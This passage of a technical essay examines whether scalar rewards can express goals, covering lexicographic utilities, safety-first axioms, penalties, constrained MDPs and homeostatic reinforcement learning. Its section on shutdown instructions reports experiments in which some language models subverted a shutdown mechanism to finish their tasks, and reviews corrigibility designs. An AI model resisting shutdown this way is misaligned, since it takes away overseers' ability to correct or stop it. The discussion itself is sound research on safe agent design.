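Gödel's theorem establishes that each theory is stronger than the last, but not that each step is worth as much as the first. A judge could consistently value the theories at 1 − 2^(−i). The theorem limits what real-valued rewards can measure, but that doesn't prevent an agent trained on them from attempting the task. The agent may still understand a request for the strongest theory it can write, and if its outcomes are certain, even the squeezed rewards favour that theory.

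Alexander also applies the argument to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ. The two had asked their critics to explain what was wrong with measuring intelligence by a real number. Alexander replies that there might be an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another machine significantly more intelligent than all of them. Because Υ lies between 0 and 1, the differences in Υ between successive machines in any such series must approach zero. This is a good reason not to treat a small difference in Υ as a small difference in intelligence, but it doesn't show whether Υ ranks machines correctly.

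### Two buttons

A very large finite reward cannot always replace an infinite one. Alexander's counterexample is an environment with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on through the powers of two, and nothing on other presses. An agent that values an infinite reward above any finite total should always press blue, however long it has to wait.

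Now replace the infinite payment with 1,000,000.

| Latest blue press that paid | Presses until the next payment | Blue's average per press during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2^18 = 262,144 | 262,144 | 3.81 |
| 2^19 = 524,288 | 524,288 | 1.91 |
| 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 |

After press 2^20, the next million is more than a million presses away, and pressing red would earn more in the meantime, so the agent switches to red and never returns. Discounting makes the agent switch sooner. At γ = 0.99, pressing red forever is worth 100, while the next blue payment is worth only about 34 after 1,024 blue presses. An infinite payment would still be infinite after any such discount.

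The payments could grow, for instance to 1,000,000 × 2^j at press 2^j, so that the agent averages two million per press over each wait. Alexander objects that the designer is then writing the correct actions into the reward, which is possible only because this environment is so simple. That seems right, and the larger payments don't help much if the agent discounts, because at γ = 0.99 they postpone the switch only from 1,024 presses to 2,048.

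The example depends on waits that grow without limit. Its state has to include the number of blue presses so far, so it has infinitely many states. If an undiscounted agent will live for m presses, no wait within its lifetime is longer than m, so a payment slightly larger than m makes blue the better choice whenever the agent can still reach another payment.

### Numbers that include infinities

Alexander suggests two repairs. One is to give up numerical rewards and let the agent learn from comparisons between actions or sequences of actions. The other is to take rewards from a larger number system.

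The simplest such system consists of formal Laurent series, which are sums such as 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number, and ε⁻¹ is larger than every real number. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power of ε where they differ. The rungs of a ladder can then have rewards of ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, with 1 for the outcome above them all. A patient's death can have a reward of −ε⁻¹.

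Each of ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³, … is infinitely larger than the one before, but no Laurent series is larger than all of them. Two richer number systems, the hyperreals and the surreals, avoid this limit, but neither is practical. The hyperreals depend on a kind of ultrafilter that logicians can prove exists but cannot exhibit. Programming with any but the simplest surreals would require sophisticated symbolic machinery. Alexander still considers the surreals the most promising number system for a general agent.

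### Utilities in order of priority

A Laurent series with two terms is in effect a pair of numbers, the first of which has absolute priority. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that expected utility theory without the continuity axiom represents preferences by lists of this kind. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem this way: preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a list of utilities (u₁, …, u_d) such that A is at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utilities are lexicographically at least as high as B's. In a lexicographic comparison, as in alphabetical order, the first entry that differs decides, so (1, −1000) beats (0, 1,000,000). If continuity also holds, a single utility is enough.

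The ladder problem can be solved by giving each reward two entries and comparing the second entries only when the first are equal. Rung i gets (0, i) and the outcome above the ladder gets (1, 0), so every step has the same size and no finite number of steps reaches that outcome.

A finite list is guaranteed only if there are finitely many outcomes. If each outcome in an endless series is infinitely better than the last, each needs its own priority level, and no finite list has enough. Shakerinava and colleagues overlook this case in their statement of the theorem.

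In general, a single real number cannot replace a pair of numbers ranked by the first entry, with the second breaking ties. Suppose a function f gave every pair of real numbers a score that preserved this order. For each x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there is an interval between their scores, and the intervals for different values of x cannot overlap. Each interval contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers x than there are fractions, so f cannot exist. If there are only finitely many pairs to compare, a single score is enough, because one can number the pairs from worst to best.

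Shakerinava and colleagues carry the theorem into MDPs. They replace rewards with events and keep the memorylessness axiom, except that an event may now also make all futures equally good, as the end of an episode does. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

This equation looks like the scalar one, but r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix has positive numbers on its diagonal, and the zeros above the diagonal prevent a lower priority from affecting a higher one. For an event that ends the episode, the whole matrix is zero.

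### Safety first

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries a list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues obtain exactly two from an axiom that they call Safety First. It assumes an unsafe outcome, written o†, such that for all gambles p and q between safe outcomes and every probability ε > 0,

ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q

An agent with these preferences would choose the worst safe outcome for certain over the best safe outcome with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the disaster o†. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes. The agent compares two gambles by their probability of safety, and considers the quality of the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are exactly equal. Utilities of (0, u) for a safe outcome and (−1, 0) for o† represent these preferences. The first entry of a gamble's expected utility is then minus the probability of disaster.

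Over time, the utility of a non-terminal event e followed by τ is

u(e·τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ) )

The first entry passes the risk back unchanged. In the second entry, the reward for e is multiplied by 1 + u₁(τ), the probability that what follows is safe. If τ ends in disaster, this factor is 0, so any reward collected on the way contributes nothing. The axiom requires this because it treats all histories that end in disaster as equally bad.

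In a planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues give an agent four steps on a small map. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 probability of disaster, and the other states, which are gray, give various rewards. From the green state, the best plan is to go left because it is safer, despite the high rewards on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the larger reward.

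Some invented rewards show the arithmetic for the green state. On the left, suppose the agent leaves one risky state and then collects 1 on each of three safe steps. On the right, it leaves two risky states and then collects 10 on each of two safe steps. We can work backwards, without discounting:

- Left: the safe steps are worth (0, 3). Leaving the green state gives 0.9 × (0, 3) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 2.7).
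- Right: the safe steps are worth (0, 20). Leaving the second risky state gives (−0.1, 18), and leaving the green state gives (−0.19, 16.2).

The agent goes left because −0.1 is greater than −0.19, and it would still go left if the rewards on the right were a million times larger.

Much of MDP theory still holds after this change. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, and that the agent can find it by looking one step ahead with the optimal values. An MDP with constraints may have no such policy. Their proof assumes multipliers below 1, whereas the safety-first equation has a multiplier of exactly 1 on the risk. The result still holds for that equation if rewards are discounted, because the agent can first find the actions that minimise risk and then maximise discounted reward among them.

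This seems to conflict with Abel and Ho's comparison of languages for goals, which lists lexicographic preferences as not supporting dynamic programming. The difference may lie in how exact the values must be. A small error in the estimated values causes only a small loss with scalar rewards, but with lexicographic rewards an error of one part in a billion in the first entry can override any difference in the second. There is also little theory about learning such objectives from experience. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* that earlier theoretical work on reinforcement learning dealt mainly with a single objective.

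### A large enough penalty

In any one finite MDP, an ordinary penalty can achieve the same result as strict priority. Let ρ(π) be the probability of disaster under policy π, and V(π) its expected reward, from a given starting state. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between two of them, δ, and a largest difference in expected reward, W. Now subtract a penalty c whenever disaster happens, without discounting, so that a policy's score is V(π) − cρ(π). If π is safer than π′, then

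[V(π) − cρ(π)] − [V(π′) − cρ(π′)] ≥ cδ − W

This is positive if c is greater than W/δ, so the safer policy always scores higher. If two policies are equally risky, the penalties cancel and the policy with more reward scores higher. Ranking the deterministic policies by a single number therefore gives exactly the lexicographic order.

In the invented example, going right adds 0.09 to the risk and 13.5 to the reward, so the agent goes left only if the penalty is above 150. With a penalty of 100, left scores −7.3 and right scores −2.8, so the agent goes right.

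Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a bound of the same form for tasks that end either in a goal or in an unsafe state. Their penalty is (R_max − R_min) × D / C, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, D is the longest expected time to the end of the task, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. In their simplest example, the agent loses 1 per step, an unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. Without randomness, any penalty above 2 makes the agent go to the goal. As its moves become more random, C falls towards 0 and the penalty needed grows without limit. They also state that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. This can't be true for every reward function, because the rewards may already favour the safe route.

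Nangue Tasse and colleagues also let an agent estimate the penalty from its value estimates as it learns. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, this agent failed far less often than agents trained with explicit constraints, though it collected less reward. They conclude that a scalar reward is enough to solve tasks safely, at least when the only unsafe states are those that end the task. However, a penalty that is much too large slows learning.

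A delay between an unsafe action and the resulting violation can also make the necessary penalty large. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an unsafe action leads to a violation within at most H steps, and from then on the agent receives a reward of −C at every step. If rewards otherwise lie between 0 and 1, the paper's argument requires C to be greater than 1/γ^H − 1, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.1 for H = 10 and about 150 for H = 500.

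Each of these penalties is finite for a given task, but no single penalty works for a family of tasks in which the rewards or delays can grow without limit, or the differences in risk can shrink to zero. Alexander's argument is persuasive for such families. A designer can calculate a penalty for a known environment, but not one that works in every environment. Shakerinava and colleagues have the second case in mind, and they acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

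*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a penalty keeps an agent from choosing forbidden actions. If the agent's own values for its actions can range from −M to M, a penalty c on forbidden actions guarantees that it chooses permitted ones if and only if c is greater than 2M. If the values have no limit, no finite penalty can guarantee this. In a small simulated world, an agent could do its own task or bring water to a thirsty person and receive thanks worth 3. With a penalty of 1,000 for neglecting the person, the agent preferred neglect once the reward for its own task exceeded 1,003.

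Real numbers can still enforce priority over unlimited values if one squashes the values first. Balogh maps each forbidden action to a number between 0 and 1 and each permitted action to a number between 1 and 2, with an increasing function that preserves the order within each group. But large values end up almost equal, as they do with rewards of 1 − 2^(−i). With the function Balogh uses, permitted actions worth 20 and 30 both round to exactly 2 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The squashed numbers also only rank actions whose values the agent has already worked out, so the agent can't use them as rewards to add up over time.

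### Policies that randomise

A penalty above W/δ ranks all deterministic policies correctly, but not all randomized ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no scalar Markov reward can reproduce a lexicographic ordering of all policies, except in trivial cases, such as when two objectives always agree.

Suppose policies A and B are equally risky but B earns more, and policy C is safer than both but earns little. An agent that follows A, except that with a small probability η it follows C instead, is slightly safer than B, so the lexicographic order ranks it above B. But as η shrinks, the agent's scalar value approaches that of A, which is lower than that of B. For small enough η, the scalar reward therefore ranks B above the agent, contradicting the lexicographic order.

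Skalse and Abate say the whole ordering matters because a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the inferior policies correctly. This is a fair point in general, but the errors here are small. By the inequality above, a penalty c can rank two policies in the wrong order only if their risks differ by no more than W/c. If the penalty is a million times W, the scalar agent never accepts an extra risk of more than one in a million to gain reward. A finite penalty therefore amounts to strict priority with a tolerance that the designer sets.

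### The price of strict priority

A lexicographic agent will give up any amount of reward to reduce the probability of disaster even slightly, say from 0.1 to 0.0999999999. In a realistic environment, nearly every action changes the risk of disaster by some tiny amount, so exact ties would be rare and reward would hardly ever affect the agent's choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which argues for lexicographic utilities, gives the example of a robot with a strict rule against killing. The robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing a person.

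This also weakens the medical example. People accept a small risk of dying under anaesthetic to have a painful hip replaced, and surgeons agree to operate. Taken literally, a rule to avoid death above all else would forbid such operations. People seem to want a very large but finite penalty for death, which a real number can represent.

One compromise is to treat risks as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance, but an agent that applies the tolerance to each comparison separately can have circular preferences. Suppose the tolerance is one in a thousand, and three plans have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a thousand, with riskier plans earning more. The agent prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because each step adds less risk than the tolerance. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by more than the tolerance. A finite penalty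 also lets the agent accept a small added risk for enough extra reward, but it doesn't produce circular preferences.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only in cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### Shutdown instructions

An instruction to shut down is perhaps the most plausible case for strict priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) considers an agent that should never block a shutdown the human wants, never cause one the human does not want, and otherwise do its task well. The paper also requires the agent's preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. It follows that the agent's utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term, and that the shutdown term must depend on what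 the human has asked for.

If a single task is worth between 0 and 10, a finite bonus of 11 for following the instruction is enough. But an agent with k tasks could gain up to 10k by blocking a shutdown, so the bonus has to grow with k. In experiments with this structure cited in the paper, language models had three tasks to complete and received a warning that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the work.

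An infinite bonus would be large enough for any number of tasks, but the agent couldn't tell a good task outcome from a bad one, because ∞ + 3 and ∞ + 7 are equal. The paper instead uses a pair of utilities, with obedience to the shutdown instruction first and the total for the tasks second, which works for every k. The paper also recommends building this priority into the agent, since the agent may fail to learn it from people's choices. For example, if the data don't record whether the human wanted a shutdown, the agent learns whichever preference was more common.

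The argument shows that no fixed bonus works for an unlimited number of tasks whose values add up. It doesn't establish the paper's claim that lexicographic utilities are necessary. If the agent discounts later tasks and completes one per step, their total value is limited even if the tasks never end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an endless series of tasks worth 10 each has a total value of 100, so a bonus of 101 is enough.

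*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also uses real numbers to give some goals strict priority over others, by assuming that the task's utility never exceeds some bound B in absolute value. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: deference to the human, preservation of the off-switch, honesty, low impact and the task itself. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in that order, by gaps large enough that a lower priority can never outweigh a higher one. Honesty, for instance, contributes +1 or −1 times its weight, so lying instead of telling the truth lowers the sum by 2α₃. A lie could raise the two lower-priority terms by at most α₄ + 2Bα₅, so Nayebi requires 2α₃ to be greater than this. The gaps therefore have to be larger when B is larger. In a one-round game between an agent and a human with an off-switch, every optimal policy then waits for the human's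 decision and tells the truth.

In response to the problem of tiny risks, the December 2025 paper argues that a shutdown instruction is clearer than a rule such as "do not kill", and that people can prepare for the consequences of a shutdown, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. In the paper's model, the agent also chooses directly whether to obey, so all obedient actions rank equally on obedience and the agent chooses among them by how well they serve its tasks. But a real agent's actions might slightly change the probability that the off-switch works at all. If the agent ranked that probability above its tasks, it would neglect them for any improvement in the switch's reliability, however small.

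## Several objectives, constraints and risk

Strict priority is an unusually severe way to combine two objectives. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a driverless taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient, and most passengers would give up a little of one for enough of another. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues (2021), argues that for such cases general intelligence needs vector rewards, which are lists of numbers, one for each objective.

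Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce learning, imitation and fairly advanced language. They doubt that it could produce everything people do with language, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. They cite the limits of weighted sums of objectives, the difficulty of adapting to new priorities, and the many drives that animals have.

### What weighted sums miss

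Silver and colleagues pointed out that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Suppose a relief agency can send a village 10 tonnes of food, 10 tonnes of water, or 4 tonnes of each. If food has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and water has a weight of 1 − w, the shipments score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the mixed shipment never scores highest. But an agency that judges a shipment by whichever good is scarcer would score the three at 0, 0 and 4, and send the mixed one.

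On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and a weighted sum never selects a point below that line. A mixed shipment of (6, 6) lies above the line and would win with equal weights. Vamplew and colleagues say the missed options lie in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every objective.

This is a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar reward in general. The agency could give the mixed shipment a reward of 4 and the others 0. If supplies arrive a tonne at a time, the state has to include how much food and water the village has received so far, and the reward for each delivery is the increase in the smaller of the two totals.

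### Averages or outcomes

The agency could also toss a coin to choose between the first two shipments. On average the village then gets 5 tonnes of each good, which is more of both than (4, 4) provides. Whether the agency should toss the coin depends on how it applies its rule about the scarcer good. If the rule applies to each outcome, the coin toss is worth 0, because either way the village gets no food or gets no water. If the rule applies to the expected amounts, the coin toss is worth 5. The second version makes sense if the agency sends a shipment every week and the village can store what it gets, but it seems perverse for a single shipment.

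The choice between these versions also determines whether a scalar reward can express the agency's preferences. When the rule applies to each outcome, the agency maximises an expected utility, and the reward for increases in the smaller amount expresses it exactly. When the rule applies to expected amounts, the agency finds (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good but prefers a coin toss between them to either. This breaks the independence axiom, which requires a mix of two equally good options to be as good as each of them. No scalar reward can reproduce this preference, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two outcomes' rewards and can't exceed both.

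The (4, 4) example is therefore a weaker argument against scalar reward than it looks. If outcomes matter, a scalar reward on a larger state selects the mixed shipment. If averages matter, the agency shouldn't want the mixed shipment, because the coin toss beats it. The real difficulty for scalar reward is then the coin toss.

### When priorities change

Suppose a car can take a motorway, which needs 30 minutes and 4 litres of fuel, or a back road, which needs 40 minutes and 2 litres. If a litre counts as much as a minute, the total penalties are 34 and 42, and the motorway is better. If fuel becomes scarce and a litre counts as much as six minutes, the penalties are 54 and 52, and the back road is better. An agent that has learned only the totals 34 and 42 can't work out the new totals, so it has to drive both routes again under the new reward. An agent that recorded minutes and litres separately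 can switch at once.

Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent learn in advance which policies are best under different priorities. People, or the agent itself, would then select a policy, review its results, and select another if the trade-off was wrong. Separate records for each objective would also help explain a bad decision by showing what the agent gave up and gained.

These are good reasons to record objectives separately, but they concern how quickly an agent can adapt, not which goals a scalar can express. If the state included the current importance of fuel, a scalar-reward agent trained at many levels of importance would also switch at once. An agent with a vector reward still needs an exchange rate between objectives, because the car must take one road or the other.

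The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues regard several objectives and risk as special cases, so they expect a solution to the general problem to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. An algorithm that accepts vectors does accept scalars, but a vector reward defines a decision problem only together with a rule for ranking vectors. If that rule is an expected utility, the problem becomes scalar again. The critics' objection still applies to objectives that are not expected utilities, and limits on averages are among the most common of these.

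### Constraints on averages

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others at or above fixed minimums. For a factory that must keep its average emissions within a limit, r₁ could be its profit and r₂ the amount by which its emissions fall below the limit. The expected value of r₂ must then be at least 0.

| Plan | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
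| X: run at full speed | 2 | −1 |
| Y: run at half speed | 1 | 0 |
| Z: stay closed | 0 | 1 |
| Even mix of X and Z | 1 | 0 |
| Even mix of Y and Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Plan Y is preferred to plan X because X breaks the rule. When each plan is mixed with Z, both mixes obey the rule, and the mix of X and Z is preferred because it earns more than the mix of Y and Z. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

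Continuity fails too. Y is best, Z is second and X is worst, so the axiom requires some gamble between Y and X to be exactly as good as Z. But any chance of X, however small, puts the expected value of r₂ below 0 and makes the gamble worse than Z. With no chance of X, the factory gets Y for certain, which is better than Z. Bowling and colleagues also find that constraints can violate these two axioms. Their example needs one history to meet the constraint in the first argument and break it in the second, but the factory example shows that their conclusion is right.

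Instead of limiting emissions, we could penalize them by making the factory's reward r₁ + λr₂. Then X is best when λ is below 1, Z is best when λ is above 1, and all three plans are worth 1 when λ is 1, so no λ makes Y the only best plan. If the factory can't run at half speed, its best plan under the limit is a coin toss between X and Z, so a constrained MDP, unlike a lexicographic one, may have no deterministic optimal policy. No scalar reward ranks the coin toss above both X and Z.

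Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained objectives don't always fit their definition of a goal. That is accurate, but someone who cares about average emissions can answer that the definition is too narrow. The better argument for independence is that without it, a manager may not follow through on their own plan. Suppose a strike will close the factory tomorrow with probability 0.5, and otherwise the manager must choose between X and Y. Today the manager should plan on X, because X and a closure average out to (1, 0). If the strike doesn't happen and the manager applies the rule again, X is forbidden and Y is the right choice. To stick to the plan, the manager has to count emissions that a strike would have saved, even though there was no strike.

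A factory that operates for many days can do better by including a running account of its actual emissions in the state. The manager can then run the factory at full speed after a real closure, without considering closures that might have happened. But this changes the objective by replacing a limit on expected total emissions with a limit on the actual total.

### A penalty for variance

An agent's attitude to risk can break the same axiom. In a case that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action with a reward of 0 or 1. We can assume that the two first rewards are equally likely, and score a policy by the mean of its total reward minus 3 times the variance of that total.

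| Second action | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| the same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's best action depends on the reward it happened to get first. After a reward of 0 it should take 1, and after a reward of 1 it should take 0. This policy is best for any penalty above 2. If the state doesn't record the first reward, a policy that chooses actions from the state alone can't do this.

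Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of their fifth axiom, which concerns time, and say that a larger state solves it. If the state includes the first reward, a reward of 1 for the opposite action does make the right policy optimal. But the objective also violates the independence axiom. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1, but if we mix each evenly with a guaranteed total of 1, the scores become 0.75 and 1, which reverses the order. So no scalar reward can reproduce the whole objective, however much the state records.

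The reversal is also hard to defend. After receiving a reward of 1, the agent turns down another guaranteed reward of 1, only because accepting it would make its total differ from what it would have had with worse luck.

An agent can also be risk-averse by maximising the expected square root of its total reward. Such an agent prefers a certain 4 to a coin toss between 0 and 10, because the square root of 4 is 2 and the expected square root for the coin toss is about 1.6. It never turns down a certain gain. Its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and it needs to remember only its total so far to act on them. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is correct for utilities like the square root but not for a variance penalty.

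### What lower bounds can express

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies the problem of Alice and Bob with vector rewards. Alice sets a lower bound for each component, and a policy is acceptable if its expected discounted return meets every bound. Nothing is maximised, so all acceptable policies are equally good.

This solves the door task on the original two states. Let the first component of the reward be 1 each time the robot shuts a door and 0 otherwise, and let the second be the negative of the first. Miura sets the bounds at 2 and −8, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the discounted number of times the robot shuts a door must be between 2 and 8. That number is 0 if the robot leaves both doors open, about 5 if it shuts only one, and 10 if it shuts both.

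In general, some vector reward with lower bounds separates acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones if no acceptable policy has the same expected visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one. This is because the expected visits of a deterministic policy form a corner of the set of all expected visits that policies can achieve. One linear inequality can cut off a corner, so Alice needs at most one reward component for each unacceptable policy.

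That may still be a very large number, because the number of policies grows fast with the number of states. Miura gives no algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient number. The bounds also constrain only averages, which matters if Bob can randomise. A robot that tosses a coin at every door shuts half of them on average. Its discounted total of 5 meets both bounds, but it will often leave both doors open or both shut. The vector reward separates the four policies Alice listed, but it doesn't express what she wanted from each round.

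A longer list of numbers can therefore express more and still fail to express the intended goal. Skalse and Abate apply a stricter test, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly. Under this test, scalar Markov rewards can't express most tasks that involve several objectives or sensitivity to risk.

### Keeping a running total

A different fix is to put the extra numbers in the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a quantity called stock. Without discounting, stock is a starting value plus all the rewards so far. With discounting, the agent also divides the stock by γ at each step, which keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. Rewards can be vectors, and then the stock is a vector too.

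One use is for tasks with a target amount, such as collecting exactly three apples. The agent starts with a stock of −3 and gains 1 for each apple. The utility of a final stock x is f(x) = −|x|, so the agent tries to finish with its stock as close to 0 as possible. If the starting stock is −2, the same agent collects two apples, so one training run can cover many versions of the task.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that such a task has an ordinary scalar reward on the enlarged state. Without discounting, the reward for a step from stock c to stock c′ is proportional to

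f(c′) − f(c)

For the apples, the reward is 1 for each of the first three and −1 for the fourth. It is the utility that a step adds, like the reward that Bowling and colleagues derive from the vNM axioms, but it depends on a running total instead of the full history. With discounting, the method also requires that multiplying all returns by γ never changes which of two return distributions is better.

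Once the designer knows the utility function, the formula gives the reward. Designers who write a reward directly can make serious mistakes. Ávila Pires and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most risk-averse of these functions would give an acceptable score to a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

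If an objective is not an expected utility, no scalar reward on the state and stock is equivalent to it. Distributional dynamic programming can sometimes handle such objectives. For each state and stock, it stores the whole probability distribution of the return, not just the average, and it picks actions by comparing distributions. In tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, it can optimise an objective under which any chance of a negative return is unacceptable and all such chances are equally bad. This objective is not an expected utility because it violates independence. A certain 0 is better than a certain −1, but mixing either one evenly with −1 gives an equally unacceptable result.

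The extension covers only objectives that meet one condition. If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when chance picks the starting point. A variance penalty fails this condition, as the reversal between totals of 1 and 2 shows. The factory's limit on average emissions also fails it. For discounted tasks without a fixed end, the proven guarantees cover only expected utilities, and Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle any other objectives.

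Some other objectives become expected utilities with a little extra work. Conditional value-at-risk is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. For τ = 0.5, a certain return of 4 scores 4, and a coin toss between 0 and 10 scores 0. This measure breaks independence, but for a return G one can compute it as the largest value, over all starting stocks c, of

−c + (1/τ) × E[min(c + G, 0)]

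For any fixed c, the expectation is an ordinary expected utility. The agent can find the best policy for each of many starting stocks and then choose the best stock. Breaking the axiom adds only a search over one number.

Stored distributions also help when priorities change, because the agent can evaluate an old policy under a new objective without trying it again. In the Atari game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one neural network that could reach various target scores, which they selected by setting the starting stock. This approach requires a larger state, because a running total can take many values and a vector reward needs one total for each component.

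### Drives in animals

Vamplew and colleagues say that if their argument is right, natural intelligence should show signs of vector reward. Animals seek food, water, sex and company, and avoid pain. The need for salt alone involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. Some brain regions may represent different goods on a common scale, but the relative value of each good varies with the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that one signal couldn't combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days.

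A model from neuroscience shows how a single number can combine many needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) represents an animal's internal state as a list of variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level. The drive D measures the distance between the current state and the ideal one, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces D.

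If the drive is measured as straight-line distance, an animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food has a drive of 5. A drink that supplies the missing water lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. If the animal were not hungry, the same drink would lower the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. The exchange rate between water and other goods changes with the animal's condition, although the drive function is fixed and the reward is always one number. The list of needs is now part of the state, much like stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that their own formula gives the same reward.

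Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises discounted reward keeps its discounted deviation from the ideal as small as possible. In discrete steps, if Dₜ is the drive at step t, the sum of discounted rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so a larger total reward means smaller deviations. At γ = 1 the second term vanishes, and the total reward over a finite period depends only on the first and last drives. An animal could then starve for a week without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate at the end. Discounting makes it worthwhile to restore the balance early.

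The model reproduces some behaviour that a simple response to deficits can't explain. In an earlier experiment, animals received a cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to prepare for the cold. Simulated agents rewarded for drive reduction learned the same response. Later, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extended the approach to dopamine responses to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended it to eating habits. The ethanol experiment supports drive reduction, but it involves only one variable, body temperature, so it doesn't test whether animals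 combine all their needs into one number.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, concedes that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed drive function can reduce them to one scalar, and the state can include weights that change with context. Hamidi and Deacon object instead to the form of the drives. They argue that because bodily variables have lethal limits, a drive is less a quantity to maximise than a minimum to satisfy. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget has a constrained objective, and its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, doing so half the time. No scalar reward can represent such a goal, for the same reason as in the factory.

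The inference from lethal limits to a constrained objective is doubtful. An animal dies when its actual blood sugar falls too low, whatever its average across possible lives. A scalar reward can handle such a limit if the state includes blood sugar and death ends all further reward. Independence fails only if the animal has a fixed cap on its expected risk, and lethal limits don't establish that it has one. The animal could instead accept more danger whenever the food is worth it.

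Hamidi and Deacon also cite findings that individual dopamine neurons encode errors about different features, and that several independent reward pathways lead from inside the body to the dopamine system. Both findings are evidence against a single reward signal broadcast through the brain. But an agent with a single overall goal may also learn better from separate signals, and Vamplew and colleagues themselves report that splitting one reward into several can help artificial agents. So separate signals are evidence about how animals learn, but only weak evidence about whether one number could represent what they pursue.

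Choices would be better evidence. An animal with a budget for expected risk should behave like the factory manager. It should refuse a dangerous feeding ground when a moderately safe one is available, but accept a coin toss between the dangerous one and staying at home.

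## An agent that is part of its environment

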